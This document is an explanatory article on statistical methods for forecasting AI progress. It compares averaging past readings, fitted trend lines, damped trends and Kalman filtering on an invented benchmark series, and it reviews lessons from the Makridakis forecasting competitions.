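# Extrapolating trends versus averaging in forecasts of AI milestones

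## What is being extrapolated and what is being averaged

Forecasts of AI progress usually rest on a short and uneven record of benchmark scores, revenue figures, and guesses by people who follow the field. A forecaster can extrapolate by finding a trend in that record and extending it, or average by treating the variation as mostly error and taking the middle value. Extrapolation has the better-known success in AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the curve, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other attempts to forecast AI were less successful, perhaps because they tried to predict something vaguer than a chess rating.

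In an invented benchmark, an evaluator gives the strongest AI model available at the time 150 new questions of the same kind every three months and records the percentage of correct answers. The first six readings are 24, 30, 28, 40, 36 and 46. The task is to forecast what the strongest model will score a year after the last reading.

The same six readings can produce forecasts 26 points apart. Averaging them gives 34, assuming the latest value will last gives 46, and extending the best-fitting straight line through them gives 60.

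Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the 2025 survey in which AI Digest asked respondents to forecast the best score at the end of that year on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as duplicating slides. The best score at the time of the survey was 24.5%. The median forecast was 60%, so the typical respondent expected a score well above the latest value.

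### Level, trend and noise

The six readings are an indicator, meaning a repeated measurement that someone takes as evidence of progress. Behind them lies a quantity nobody observes directly, the ability of the best model at this kind of question. Its value now is the level, and the rate at which it changes is the trend, or slope. In the example the fitted line stands at 44 on the date of the last reading and climbs 4 points a quarter, so 44 is an estimate of the level and 4 an estimate of the slope. The forecast horizon is the distance from the last reading to the date in question, here four quarters. (A model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, is a different thing in spite of the name.)

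The rest is noise, the part of a reading that does not reflect the quantity of interest and does not persist. The readings miss the line by 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2 points, some above and some below. Chance could easily produce misses of this size. If a model can answer 40% of all such questions, its score on a random 150 has a standard error (the typical size of a chance miss) of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 150), or 4 points.

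Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does the same calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and also gets about 4 points for a model that solves half of them. If two models are tested once each and their answers aren't matched question by question, their scores must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test. Only one of the five steps in the invented series, the jump from 28 to 40, is that large, so the evidence of a rise comes from the six readings together.

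Wang splits the error in a benchmark score into two parts: variation in a model's answers from run to run, and error from the particular sample of questions in the benchmark. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs of each model on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, though the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one benchmark of 100 questions. Repeating the test does not reduce the error from the question sample, as *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) stresses in its analysis of 16 models on 99 programming problems. The hypothetical evaluator writes new questions each quarter, so this error makes its scores vary from quarter to quarter. A fixed benchmark reuses the same questions, so its scores can agree closely with one another and still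 all be too high.

Forecasters often want to predict the date of an event, called a milestone, rather than a score. AI forecasts deal with two kinds of milestone. A capability milestone, such as the first score of 80% on the invented benchmark, depends on what an AI system can do. A policy milestone, such as a law taking effect, depends on the decision of a government or other institution. Indicators are relevant to both, but a benchmark score is much more directly related to capability milestones.

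### Three things called averaging

"Averaging" can mean at least three different operations on this kind of evidence, and advice about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

One can average past readings of a single series. If the errors are independent and each is about 4 points, the mean of six has an error of about 4/√6, or 1.6 points. The price is that the mean is old. In the example it describes the middle of the record, two and a half quarters before the last reading, and with a slope of 4 points a quarter it lies 10 points below the current level. Exponential smoothing reduces the lag by giving recent readings more weight. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, gives the rule:

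new average = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × previous average

With α at one half and a starting value of 24, the six readings smooth to about 40, closer to the line's 44 but still below it. Armstrong recommends combining estimates when measures of the level are unreliable. His example is an election, where one can average polls by several firms, or successive polls by one firm if nothing major changed between them.

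Forecasters can also average different indicators. Armstrong's example is the crime rate, which police reports and a survey of victims both measure. If the two disagree and nobody can find out why, he suggests averaging them. The AI counterpart is a composite index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. This dilutes the peculiarities of any single benchmark, such as a batch of faulty questions or a laboratory's special effort on the test it prefers to list first in its announcements.

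The remaining kind of averaging is across forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the AI Digest survey's aggregate forecast was the median of each forecaster's own median. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a classroom demonstration in which Jack Soll of Duke University asks students to guess the value of the nickels that fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The guesses range from $20 to $2,000 and average $70, while the true value is $69. One randomly chosen person's guess is off by $45 on average, compared with $35 for the average of two people's guesses and $30 for the average of three. The improvement depends on guesses falling on both sides of the truth, so that high guesses offset low ones.

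### The error that survives

All three kinds of averaging work on the same principle and have the same blind spot. Write each input as the truth, plus an error *b* that every input shares, plus an error *e* of its own:

input = truth + *b* + *e*

Average many inputs and the *e* terms tend to cancel. The *b* comes through whole.

In a series of past readings, *b* might come from which questions happened to be in a fixed set. Across benchmarks, it might come from all of them posing tidy problems with quick feedback. Epoch AI argues, for example, that a high score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, does not show that AI can automate real AI research, which has large code bases and many things going on at once. Combining RE-Bench with other tidy benchmarks in an index would not fix this problem.

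The AI Digest survey gives a real example of *b* among forecasters. One question asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave all respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and with hindsight Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Adding respondents would not have corrected the outdated figure, since all of them were given it. But that figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents wrote of revenue doubling or tripling each year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents' errors on both the starting level and the growth rate were therefore mostly in the same direction, too low.

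Errors are often only partly shared, and averaging then helps up to a limit. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be "remarkably low". Suppose, for example, that all sources are equally accurate and any two have errors with a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average of *n* sources is then (0.5 + 0.5/*n*) times that of one source. Because this variance never falls below half that of one source, a hundred such sources are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

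### How much of the slope to use

Extrapolating a fitted line already involves averaging, since all six readings contribute to the line's level and slope. One can also average several benchmarks into an index and extrapolate the index, or extrapolate each benchmark and average the results. The two orders give the same answer if the trends are straight lines, the weights are equal and the readings fall on the same dates. They can differ considerably if the trends are curves or the benchmarks start and stop at different times.

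The decision that separates the forecasts is whether to use the slope, and how much of it:

forecast = level + *w* × slope × horizon

Here *w* is the share of the estimated slope that the forecaster trusts. At *w* = 0 the forecast is flat, and at *w* = 1 it is full extrapolation. A damped trend lies in between, and its slope shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead. The options give the following results on the invented benchmark.

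| Method | Level (%) | Slope used (points per quarter) | Forecast one year on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all six readings | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Latest reading persists | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Fitted line, half the slope | 44 | 2 | 52 |
| Fitted line, full slope | 44 | 4 | 60 |
| Latest reading plus average past change | 46 | 4.4 | 63.6 |

The last row is the drift method, which *Introduction to Forecasting* writes as the last reading plus the horizon times (last reading − first reading)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of readings. It is easy to do in one's head, but its slope depends on only the first and last readings, so noise in either directly affects the forecast.

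Averaging the last two rows gives 61.8, but this is less of a safeguard than it looks because both methods assume that the climb continues at its past pace. If the pace changes, both will be wrong, and their shared assumption is a *b* in the sense above. To hedge against that, a forecaster has to either lower *w* or add a forecast that does not assume a constant slope. The right *w* depends on how steep the trend is compared with the noise and on how far ahead the question lies.

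### The no-change forecast

The second row of the table is the no-change forecast, also called the naive forecast, which is the simplest baseline for everything else. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods for forecasting demand, explains when it is the best available. If a quantity moves by random steps and keeps whatever it gains or loses, the latest value contains all the useful information. If it only varies randomly around a fixed level, the mean of the whole history is the best forecast. The invented benchmark fits neither description well, since it seems to have a trend.

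The no-change forecast is harder to beat than it sounds. The same chapter cites Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve on it. For AI benchmarks over a year, it is often easy to beat, so beating it does not necessarily show that a method is good. It also cannot date a milestone above the latest reading, so it never reaches 80%, while the fitted line does so after nine quarters.

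### Scoring a forecast

For a quantity the simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome whatever its direction. *Error measures* defines it this way, and averaging it over many forecasts gives the mean absolute error. For OSWorld, where the best score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%:

- median forecast: |60 − 72.6| = 12.6 points
- no-change forecast: |24.5 − 72.6| = 48.1 points

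Outcomes can be uncertain too. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it, which raised the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another, let alone with dollars. To make errors on different scales comparable, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposes dividing a method's errors by the average one-step error of the no-change forecast on the past data. A value of 2 means the method's errors are twice as large as that average.

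For the probability of an event the usual score is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models in several areas:

- cybersecurity, median forecast 60%, happened: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16
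- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, median forecast 30%, happened: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

The autonomy rating also rose, which was given a 65% chance and scores 0.12. The mean of the three scores is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time (0.25), though three questions are far too few to judge anybody by. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

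Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). Under absolute error, the honest answer would score 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so forecasters would learn to claim certainty.

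Published Brier scores come on two scales. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2, twice those from the common formula for yes-or-no questions. In its example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, the lowest, and so best, score possible from repeating one probability. That base rate, or an estimate of it from past records, serves as a baseline for probability forecasts, roughly as the no-change forecast does for forecasts of quantities.

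## When a noisy trend is worth extrapolating

Whether a slope is worth using depends mainly on how precisely the readings determine it. Suppose the underlying level changes by the same amount *b* every period, and each reading differs from it by an independent random error of typical size *s*. In this simplest case, a forecaster with *n* equally spaced readings can calculate exactly how large an error to expect from the average and from the fitted line.

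### The rule for a constant slope

The mean of the readings estimates the level at their mean date, which is halfway through the record. Let *D* be the time from that date to the forecast date. For six quarterly readings and a forecast four quarters after the last one, *D* is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 quarters.

A forecaster who predicts the mean goes wrong in two ways. Chance misses give the mean an average squared error of *s*²/*n*, and the forecast ignores the distance *bD* that the level travels after the mean date. So:

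squared error of the average = *s*²/*n* + *b*²*D*²

The fitted line starts from the same mean and adds the estimated slope times *D*. This removes the systematic miss, but the estimated slope has an error of its own. The typical size of that error, the standard error of the slope, is *s*/√*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the reading dates from their mean. For equally spaced readings *S* = *n*(*n*² − 1)/12. The error in the slope is uncorrelated with the error in the mean, so the squared errors add up:

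squared error of the line = *s*²/*n* + *D*²*s*²/*S*

The two expressions differ only in what multiplies *D*², so the line is more accurate exactly when *b*² is larger than *s*²/*S*, that is, when the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. This condition does not depend on the horizon. If extrapolating is right for one quarter ahead, it is also right for ten years ahead, provided the slope stays constant (a large assumption over ten years). A longer horizon only increases the extra error from choosing the wrong method.

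Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) gives a more general version of this rule, the condition under which a regression predicts better without a variable that belongs in the true model. If that variable is time and the only other term is a constant, the condition reduces to *s*² > *b*²*S*. A forecaster can thus be right to ignore a real trend. This is most likely when the data are noisy, the effect is small, and the observations are few or cover a narrow range.

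The invented benchmark has six readings and noise of 4 points, so *S* is 17.5 and the standard error of the slope is 4/√17.5, or 0.96 points a quarter. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of a forecast four quarters ahead, for a steep and a shallow true slope. The no-change forecast has an average squared error of *s*² + (4*b*)², because it includes the full noise of one reading and leaves out four quarters of growth.

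| Method | Error in points, true slope 3 | Error in points, true slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all six readings | 19.6 | 3.6 |
| Latest reading persists | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Fitted line | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The line's error is the same in both columns because it depends only on the noise and the dates. At a slope of 3, the average's error is three times the line's, while at 0.5 the average is the most accurate of the three forecasts. The no-change forecast is the most accurate only for slopes from about 0.7 to 1.3 points a quarter. This range depends on the horizon, though the comparison between the average and the line does not. One quarter ahead, the line is more accurate than the no-change forecast at any slope.

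These are errors in forecasting the underlying level. Next year's published score will have its own noise, which adds 16 to every squared error. This raises the line's error from 6.4 points to 7.6 but doesn't change the ranking.

Longer records make the slope estimate much more precise, because *S* grows roughly with the cube of *n*. Twelve quarterly readings instead of six would cut the slope's standard error from 0.96 to 0.33. Testing twice as often over about the same period would also give twelve readings, but would cut the error only to 0.67.

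### Using part of the slope

The rule refers to the true slope, but a forecaster has only an estimate, whose square is on average too large by *s*²/*S*. After correcting for this, the evidence favours the line when the fitted slope is more than √2 (about 1.4) times its standard error. The usual significance test requires about 2 standard errors, or 2.8 if the forecaster must also estimate the noise from the same six readings. A slope can therefore be worth using before it is statistically significant. In the invented benchmark, the fitted slope of 4 is more than four times its standard error, so it passes both tests.

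All-or-nothing rules have a drawback, though. Chance makes some fitted slopes too steep and others too shallow, and the steep ones are more likely to pass. The slopes that forecasters keep are then too steep on average. A better approach is to multiply every fitted slope by a share *w*. If the forecaster measures the distance from the mean date, so that *w* = 0 gives the average and *w* = 1 the line, the share with the smallest expected squared error is:

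*w* = *b*² / (*b*² + *s*²/*S*)

For a true slope of 3, *w* is 0.91, and for 0.5 it is 0.21. The errors in the example would fall to 6.1 and 3.3 points, slightly lower than those of the best method in each column of the table. At the break-even point, where the slope equals its standard error, *w* is one half.

A forecaster who needs this formula doesn't know *b*, but may know how steep such trends tend to be, for instance from a dozen similar benchmarks. The typical size of those slopes can then replace *b* in the formula. If they are usually around 3 points a quarter, the forecaster can use nearly the full fitted slope of a noisy new series, but if they are usually around 0.5, most of a steep fitted slope is probably noise.

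### When the slope itself changes

Now suppose the slope takes a random step of typical size *q* every quarter instead of staying constant. Even a forecaster who knows today's level and slope exactly will have a squared error of *q*²*h*(*h* + 1)(2*h* + 1)/6 at a horizon of *h* quarters, because an early change in the slope affects every later quarter. If *q* is 1 point a quarter, the typical error is 5.5 points after four quarters and 14.3 after eight.

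A slope that wanders in this way has no tendency to return to earlier values, so today's slope is still the best guess for next year's. But old readings now carry less information about today's slope, so the forecaster has to rely on recent ones. This makes the estimate noisier and lowers the share *w* worth using.

Other kinds of change justify shrinking the slope even when the forecaster knows the current slope exactly. McKenzie and Gardner (2009), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, describe a series whose slope carries over from one period to the next with probability φ, apart from small gradual changes, and is otherwise replaced by an unrelated one. If the new slopes average zero, the expected slope *k* periods ahead is the current slope times φᵏ. If φ is 0.8 and the current slope is 3 points per quarter, the expected gain over four quarters is 3 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41), or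 7.1 points, compared with 12 on a straight line.

With φ at 0.8, extending the full slope is better than a flat forecast up to five quarters ahead. From six quarters on, the flat forecast has the smaller expected squared error, even if the forecaster knows the current slope exactly.

Much depends on the assumption that new slopes are zero on average. That assumption is reasonable for a warehouse's thousands of products, some gaining and some losing sales. But when a technology has improved for decades, a slowdown probably leads to slower improvement rather than none, so a forecaster should shrink the slope towards its usual long-run value instead of towards zero.

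### Smoothing the level and the slope

Forecasters handle changing levels and slopes by giving recent readings more weight. The crudest way is to average only the last few. In the example with a slope of 0.5, the mean of the last three or four readings has an error of 3.4 points, a little better than the mean of all six. The exact number of readings averaged usually matters little. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, tries several numbers on a series of 99 values. Averaging the last 3, 5 or 9 values gives root-mean-square errors of 104, 102 and 104, compared with 122 for the latest value alone and 118 for an average of 19.

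Exponential smoothing, whose formula appeared earlier as a weighted average, can also be written as a correction:

new level = old level + α × (reading − old level)

Nau interprets α as the fraction of each error that the forecaster attributes to a lasting change in the level. Setting α = 1 gives the no-change forecast, and at α = 0 new readings have no effect.

On a steady trend, this method eventually lags by a constant amount. The smoothed level keeps up with a slope of *b* only if each correction equals *b*, so each forecast must be too low by *b*/α. With a slope of 4 and α at one half, the forecasts are 8 points too low, and the smoothed level is still 4 points too low after each correction. This is why smoothing the six readings gave about 40 when the line was at 44.

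The difference in lag between two averages can be used to measure a trend's slope. On a steady trend, an average with α at 0.5 lags by one period's growth and an average with α at 0.2 lags by four, so the gap between them is three times the slope. Frank (2024), in *A biological circuit to anticipate trend*, shows that a simple circuit in a cell could use such a gap to predict, for example, whether a nutrient will become more or less plentiful. Traders use the same calculation on asset prices. Frank finds that averages whose lags differ more give fewer false signals but take longer to detect a change of direction.

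Holt's method, which dates from around 1960, keeps a separate running estimate of the slope. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor φ to it, and the result is known as the damped trend. One set of equations covers both methods, with φ = 1 for Holt's:

forecast = old level + φ × old slope

error = reading − forecast

new level = forecast + α × error

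new slope = φ × old slope + αγ × error

forecast *h* periods ahead = new level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × new slope

The constant γ, like α, usually lies between 0 and 1, and a larger γ makes the slope respond faster. Suppose a forecaster of the invented benchmark starts with the fitted line's level of 44 and slope of 4, sets α to 0.5 and γ to 0.4, and then gets a seventh reading of 54.

| Step | Holt (φ = 1) | Damped trend (φ = 0.9) |
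|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the seventh reading | 44 + 4 = 48 | 44 + 3.6 = 47.6 |
| Error | 6 | 6.4 |
| New level | 48 + 0.5 × 6 = 51 | 47.6 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 50.8 |
| New slope | 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 | 3.6 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 4.9 |
| Forecast four quarters later | 71.8 | 65.9 |
| Limit of the forecast | none | 94.7 |

Holt's forecast passes 100% after ten more quarters, which is impossible for a percentage of correct answers. The damped forecast stays below 100% only by luck, because its equations don't include a ceiling. An S-curve would include one, since it levels off at a maximum. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for forecasting technologies that follow S-curves, though which curve suits AI data is a separate question.

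Small changes in φ greatly affect distant forecasts. The total forecast rise is the slope times φ/(1 − φ), which amounts to 4 periods of growth at φ = 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.98. *Trend methods*, a textbook chapter, recommends keeping φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because damping is very strong below that range and hard to distinguish from no damping above it. In McKenzie and Gardner's model, φ/(1 − φ) is also the average number of periods for which a slope persists. A forecaster using quarterly data who expects spells of steady growth to last about three years (12 quarters) would therefore set φ at 12/13, or about 0.92.

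In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie saw damping as a precaution for noisy or erratic series. They were responding to a forecasting competition in which straight-line trends typically overshot at long horizons. By 2009 they had reversed their view and treated the straight line as the approximation. They argued that most series behave more as if their slopes last for a while and then change, and that a straight line approximates this behavior well over short horizons. They add that if slopes do restart suddenly, the error bands around a damped forecast should be much wider than the standard formula gives.

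A forecaster who fits α, γ and φ to past data does not have to decide in advance between averaging and extrapolating. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) lists eleven special cases of the damped trend method, including the simple average, the no-change forecast, Holt's method and a fixed straight line. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to 3,003 series from a later competition, some damping of the slope gave the best fit for 70 to 84% of them, depending on the starting values.

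Updating the slope makes forecast error grow faster with the horizon. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives the error variance of Holt's method *h* periods ahead as the one-period variance times 1 + Σ(α + *j*αγ)², with *j* running from 1 to *h* − 1. With the weights used above, the typical error is 1.9 times the one-period error at four quarters and 3.7 times at eight. If γ is zero, so that new readings never alter the slope, the multiples are only 1.3 and 1.7, but these smaller multiples hold only if the slope is constant and the forecaster started with the right one.

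### The Kalman filter

Holt's method leaves the forecaster to choose α and γ. The Kalman filter calculates the corresponding weights at every step from two quantities, the noise in the readings (*s*) and the typical change in the slope per period (*q*). Besides the level and slope it requires three measures of uncertainty: the variance *V* of the forecast level, the variance *U* of the slope, and the covariance *C* between their errors. The covariance matters because an overestimated slope also makes the forecast level too high, so an error in the forecast is evidence about the slope. The updates are:

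new level = forecast + *V*/(*V* + *s*²) × error

new slope = old slope + *C*/(*V* + *s*²) × error

Each reading reduces the uncertainty. *V* and *C* both shrink by the factor *s*²/(*V* + *s*²), and *U* falls by *C*²/(*V* + *s*²). The passage of time then increases it again:

next *V* = *V* + 2*C* + *U* + *q*²

next *C* = *C* + *U* + *q*²

next *U* = *U* + *q*²

In the earlier example, the seventh reading is 54 and the fitted line forecasts 48. If the slope is constant (*q* = 0) and *s*² is 16, *V* is 13.9 and *C* is 3.2 just before the reading arrives. The weight on the level is 13.9/29.9 = 0.46 and the weight on the slope is 3.2/29.9 = 0.107. The error of 6 points therefore raises the level to 50.8 and the slope to 4.64, the same values as fitting a new line through all seven readings.

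If the slope is constant, its weight keeps falling as the record grows, to 0.014 by the twentieth reading. If the slope can change by about 1 point a quarter, its weight for the seventh reading is 0.136 instead. The weights then settle at about 0.51 for the level and 0.175 for the slope, close to the 0.5 and 0.2 in the Holt example. This fits McKenzie and Gardner's observation that Holt's method gives the best possible forecasts when the slope follows a random walk.

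The filter can also start from a guess about the slope. If the guess is zero with a typical error of *v*, and the slope is constant, its estimate is the fitted slope times *v*²/(*v*² + *s*²/*S*). This is the share *w* from before, with *v* in place of the unknown *b*. Statisticians usually estimate *s* and *q* by choosing the values that make the past forecast errors most probable. Six readings are far too few to estimate *q* that way, so a forecaster has to take it from longer or similar series.

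### Random walk with drift

In the constant-slope case, all the noise was temporary: a reading that came out too high had no effect on the next one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, make the opposite assumption about the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They work with the logarithm of cost, so a constant slope is a constant percentage change, and model it as a random walk with drift:

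this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock

Each shock has a typical size *K* and permanently shifts the series. If an unexpected breakthrough makes solar panels 15% cheaper this year, the model applies next year's expected decline to the lower price. A model with a fixed trend line would instead predict that the price returns to its old path.

When shocks are permanent, the drift method described earlier becomes the best choice. The latest value is the current level, with no noise to average away, and the readings between the first and the last add no information about the drift.

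If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast *h* years ahead is:

*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The *h*²/*m* term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which adds the same amount to the forecast error every year. At short horizons, the typical error grows with the square root of *h*. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that the error grows almost in proportion to *h*.

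For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 a year and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. With these numbers, the formula gives the following prices as a percentage of the 2013 price, with a range of two typical errors either way.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67–123% |
| 5 | 61% | 30–125% |
| 10 | 37% | 12–109% |
| 17 | 18% | 4–84% |

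Even these ranges are too narrow if one good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore allow shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. They estimate the strength of the correlation by comparing past forecasts with outcomes for 53 technologies together, because the individual series are too short to show it. Allowing for this correlation roughly doubles the expected squared error at long horizons. They estimate a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, compared with 1 to 2% under the simpler formula.

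When a record is short, the expected error of a forecast depends heavily on whether the noise is assumed to be temporary or permanent. On the first six readings of the invented benchmark, the fitted line and the random walk with drift give forecasts for a year ahead that differ by less than 4 points. But the typical error in forecasting the published score is 7.6 points under the line's assumptions and 19 under the random walk's. Because the forecaster has to estimate *K* from only five changes, Farmer and Lafond's correction doubles the random walk's squared error, which raises its typical error to 27 points.

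The order of the changes gives some evidence of whether the variation is mostly temporary noise or permanent shocks. Temporary noise makes a series zigzag, because a smaller rise or a fall usually follows a reading that is too high by chance. Permanent shocks don't produce this pattern. The changes in the invented benchmark are +6, −2, +12, −4 and +10, a clear zigzag, and the size of the test implies a sampling error of about 4 points per reading, which is temporary noise. Five changes alone would be weak evidence, but together with the known sampling error they favour the fitted line and its narrower range.

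## What other fields show about trends and averages

Forecasters can calculate how much of a slope to use if they know the slope and the noise, but with real series they know neither. Business and economic forecasters have therefore compared methods on large collections of past data. A forecasting competition is in effect a very large backtest, in which the organizers withhold the last few values of each series, have every method forecast them, and compare the errors.

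### The Makridakis competitions

The best-known competitions are named after Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the first. Seven experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from firms, industries, national economies and population statistics. Forecasts extended up to six years ahead for the 181 yearly series, eight quarters for the 203 quarterly series and 18 months for the 617 monthly series.

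No method was best on every kind of data. On yearly series, methods that ignore the trend did badly. Simple exponential smoothing, which extends the latest smoothed level as a flat line, did progressively worse as the horizon grew. Among the 21 methods that forecast all 1,001 series, Holt's method, which adds a slope, had an average rank about one place better than that of simple smoothing on yearly data and 0.15 places worse on monthly data (both after seasonal adjustment). Over all the series together, the two ranks differed by 0.01, so the overall ranking hid almost all of the trend's effect.

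Yearly data favour extrapolating a trend partly because a series can grow more between yearly readings than between monthly ones, while the error in each reading need not be larger. This advantage comes from the amount of growth relative to the error rather than from the length of the interval itself. An AI indicator that grows as much in a quarter as company sales do in several years would probably behave more like the yearly series in this respect, even if measured monthly.

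Makridakis and colleagues suspected that some of the sophisticated methods extrapolated too much trend. A later review, *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020), reports that the best method in the first competition by average percentage error was seasonally adjusted simple smoothing, which uses no slope. Over 60% of the series were monthly, though, so this result is weak evidence about series with strong growth.

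The first competition also tested averages of forecasts. A simple average of six methods was more accurate than any of the six. An average weighted by how well each method had fitted the past data also did well, but was less accurate than the simple one. Two of the six methods forecast a flat line and three projected a slope, so the simple average included only part of the slope. Its success may have come partly from this reduced slope and partly from errors that offset one another.

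The second competition ran in real time, so participants could use what they knew about the companies and economies in the data. Armstrong says they did not, perhaps because they had no systematic way to do so.

The third round, published in 2000, used 3,003 series and reached conclusions similar to those of the first two, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. The International Institute of Forecasters counts 645 of the series as yearly. Hyndman lists the Theta method and two commercial packages, ForecastPro and ForecastX, as the most accurate overall. In *Unmasking the Theta Method* (2003), Hyndman and Billah showed that Theta amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus a constant drift, equal to half the slope of a line fitted to the whole series. So one of the most accurate methods in the competition came close to setting *w* at one half for every series.

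### What the later rounds changed

The fourth competition was much larger, with 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The organizers' benchmark was also a combination. It was the simple average of three exponential smoothing forecasts, one with no slope, one with a full slope and one with a damped slope. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat this benchmark, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

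The winner nevertheless mixed statistical methods with machine learning, and its error was close to 10% lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up averaged eight methods, using a machine-learning algorithm to choose the weights. A more traditional entry, described in *M4 forecasts* (2019), combined simple autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own recent values, with a damped trend.

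*The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top two entries used cross-learning, in which a method learns from many series how to forecast each one. Adjusting a new benchmark's slope towards those of similar benchmarks, as suggested earlier, is a simple version of this. But AI forecasters have far fewer than 100,000 series to learn from, and those series tend to rise and slow down for related reasons.

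A method can also win a competition because it happens to suit that competition's data. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos tested this by running leading methods from the first, third and fourth competitions on the data from all three. Theta was less competitive outside the competition where it had excelled. The fourth competition's runner-up was the most accurate on nearly every measure in all three datasets. A plain average of two standard automatic methods was almost as accurate by scaled error, and it is easier and faster to compute.

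Earlier reviews rated neural networks and the Box-Jenkins procedure (a statistical way of choosing and fitting an autoregressive model) poorly, but both later became competitive. Neural networks did so where very large collections of data were available, and Box-Jenkins did so after researchers improved the automatic choice of model. The earlier finding that combining forecasts improves accuracy still holds.

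The next two competitions each used one kind of data. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) covers retail sales, with related series and many periods when a product sold nothing. Makridakis and colleagues warn that results from ten American stores might not apply even to another grocery chain in the same country. The same caution applies to choosing a method for AI benchmarks based on any of these competitions.

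In *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), participants estimated the probability that each financial asset's return would fall in each fifth of the ranking. They could not significantly beat a baseline that gave every fifth the same probability. Traders have strong reasons to exploit any visible trend in prices, which tends to remove it. Betting on a trend in AI benchmark scores doesn't remove it, so this result is weak evidence about extrapolating AI capabilities, although it is relevant to forecasts of AI companies' share prices.

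### Simple and sophisticated extrapolation

Several smaller studies compared extrapolation methods before and around the time of the first competition. In *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, Armstrong (1984) collected 39 studies that compared sophisticated methods with simpler ones. The difference in accuracy was negligible in 21, while 11 favoured the sophisticated method and 7 the simple one. Later work had challenged three of the 11, and three more showed only the advantage of exponential smoothing, which was already available before 1960. Without those six, five studies favoured the sophisticated method and seven the simple one.

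Methods that adjust their own smoothing weights as new data arrive had an especially mixed record. Four studies found them more accurate, three found no difference, and three found them less accurate. Three of the four favourable results did not hold up when other researchers reexamined them. Such methods can mistake random noise for a change in the series. Armstrong cites a simulation suggesting that they help when the right weights change, but the researchers who ran it doubted that forecasters could recognize such cases in practice.

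Simple methods in this review could include a trend. Armstrong recommended removing outliers and seasonal effects, then using exponential smoothing with a trend. He also cited a simulation by Bunn in which errors grew when the model was too complex or too simple, for example when it left out a real trend. His review is therefore a good argument against fitting an elaborate curve to a short benchmark series, but it does not support ignoring the trend.

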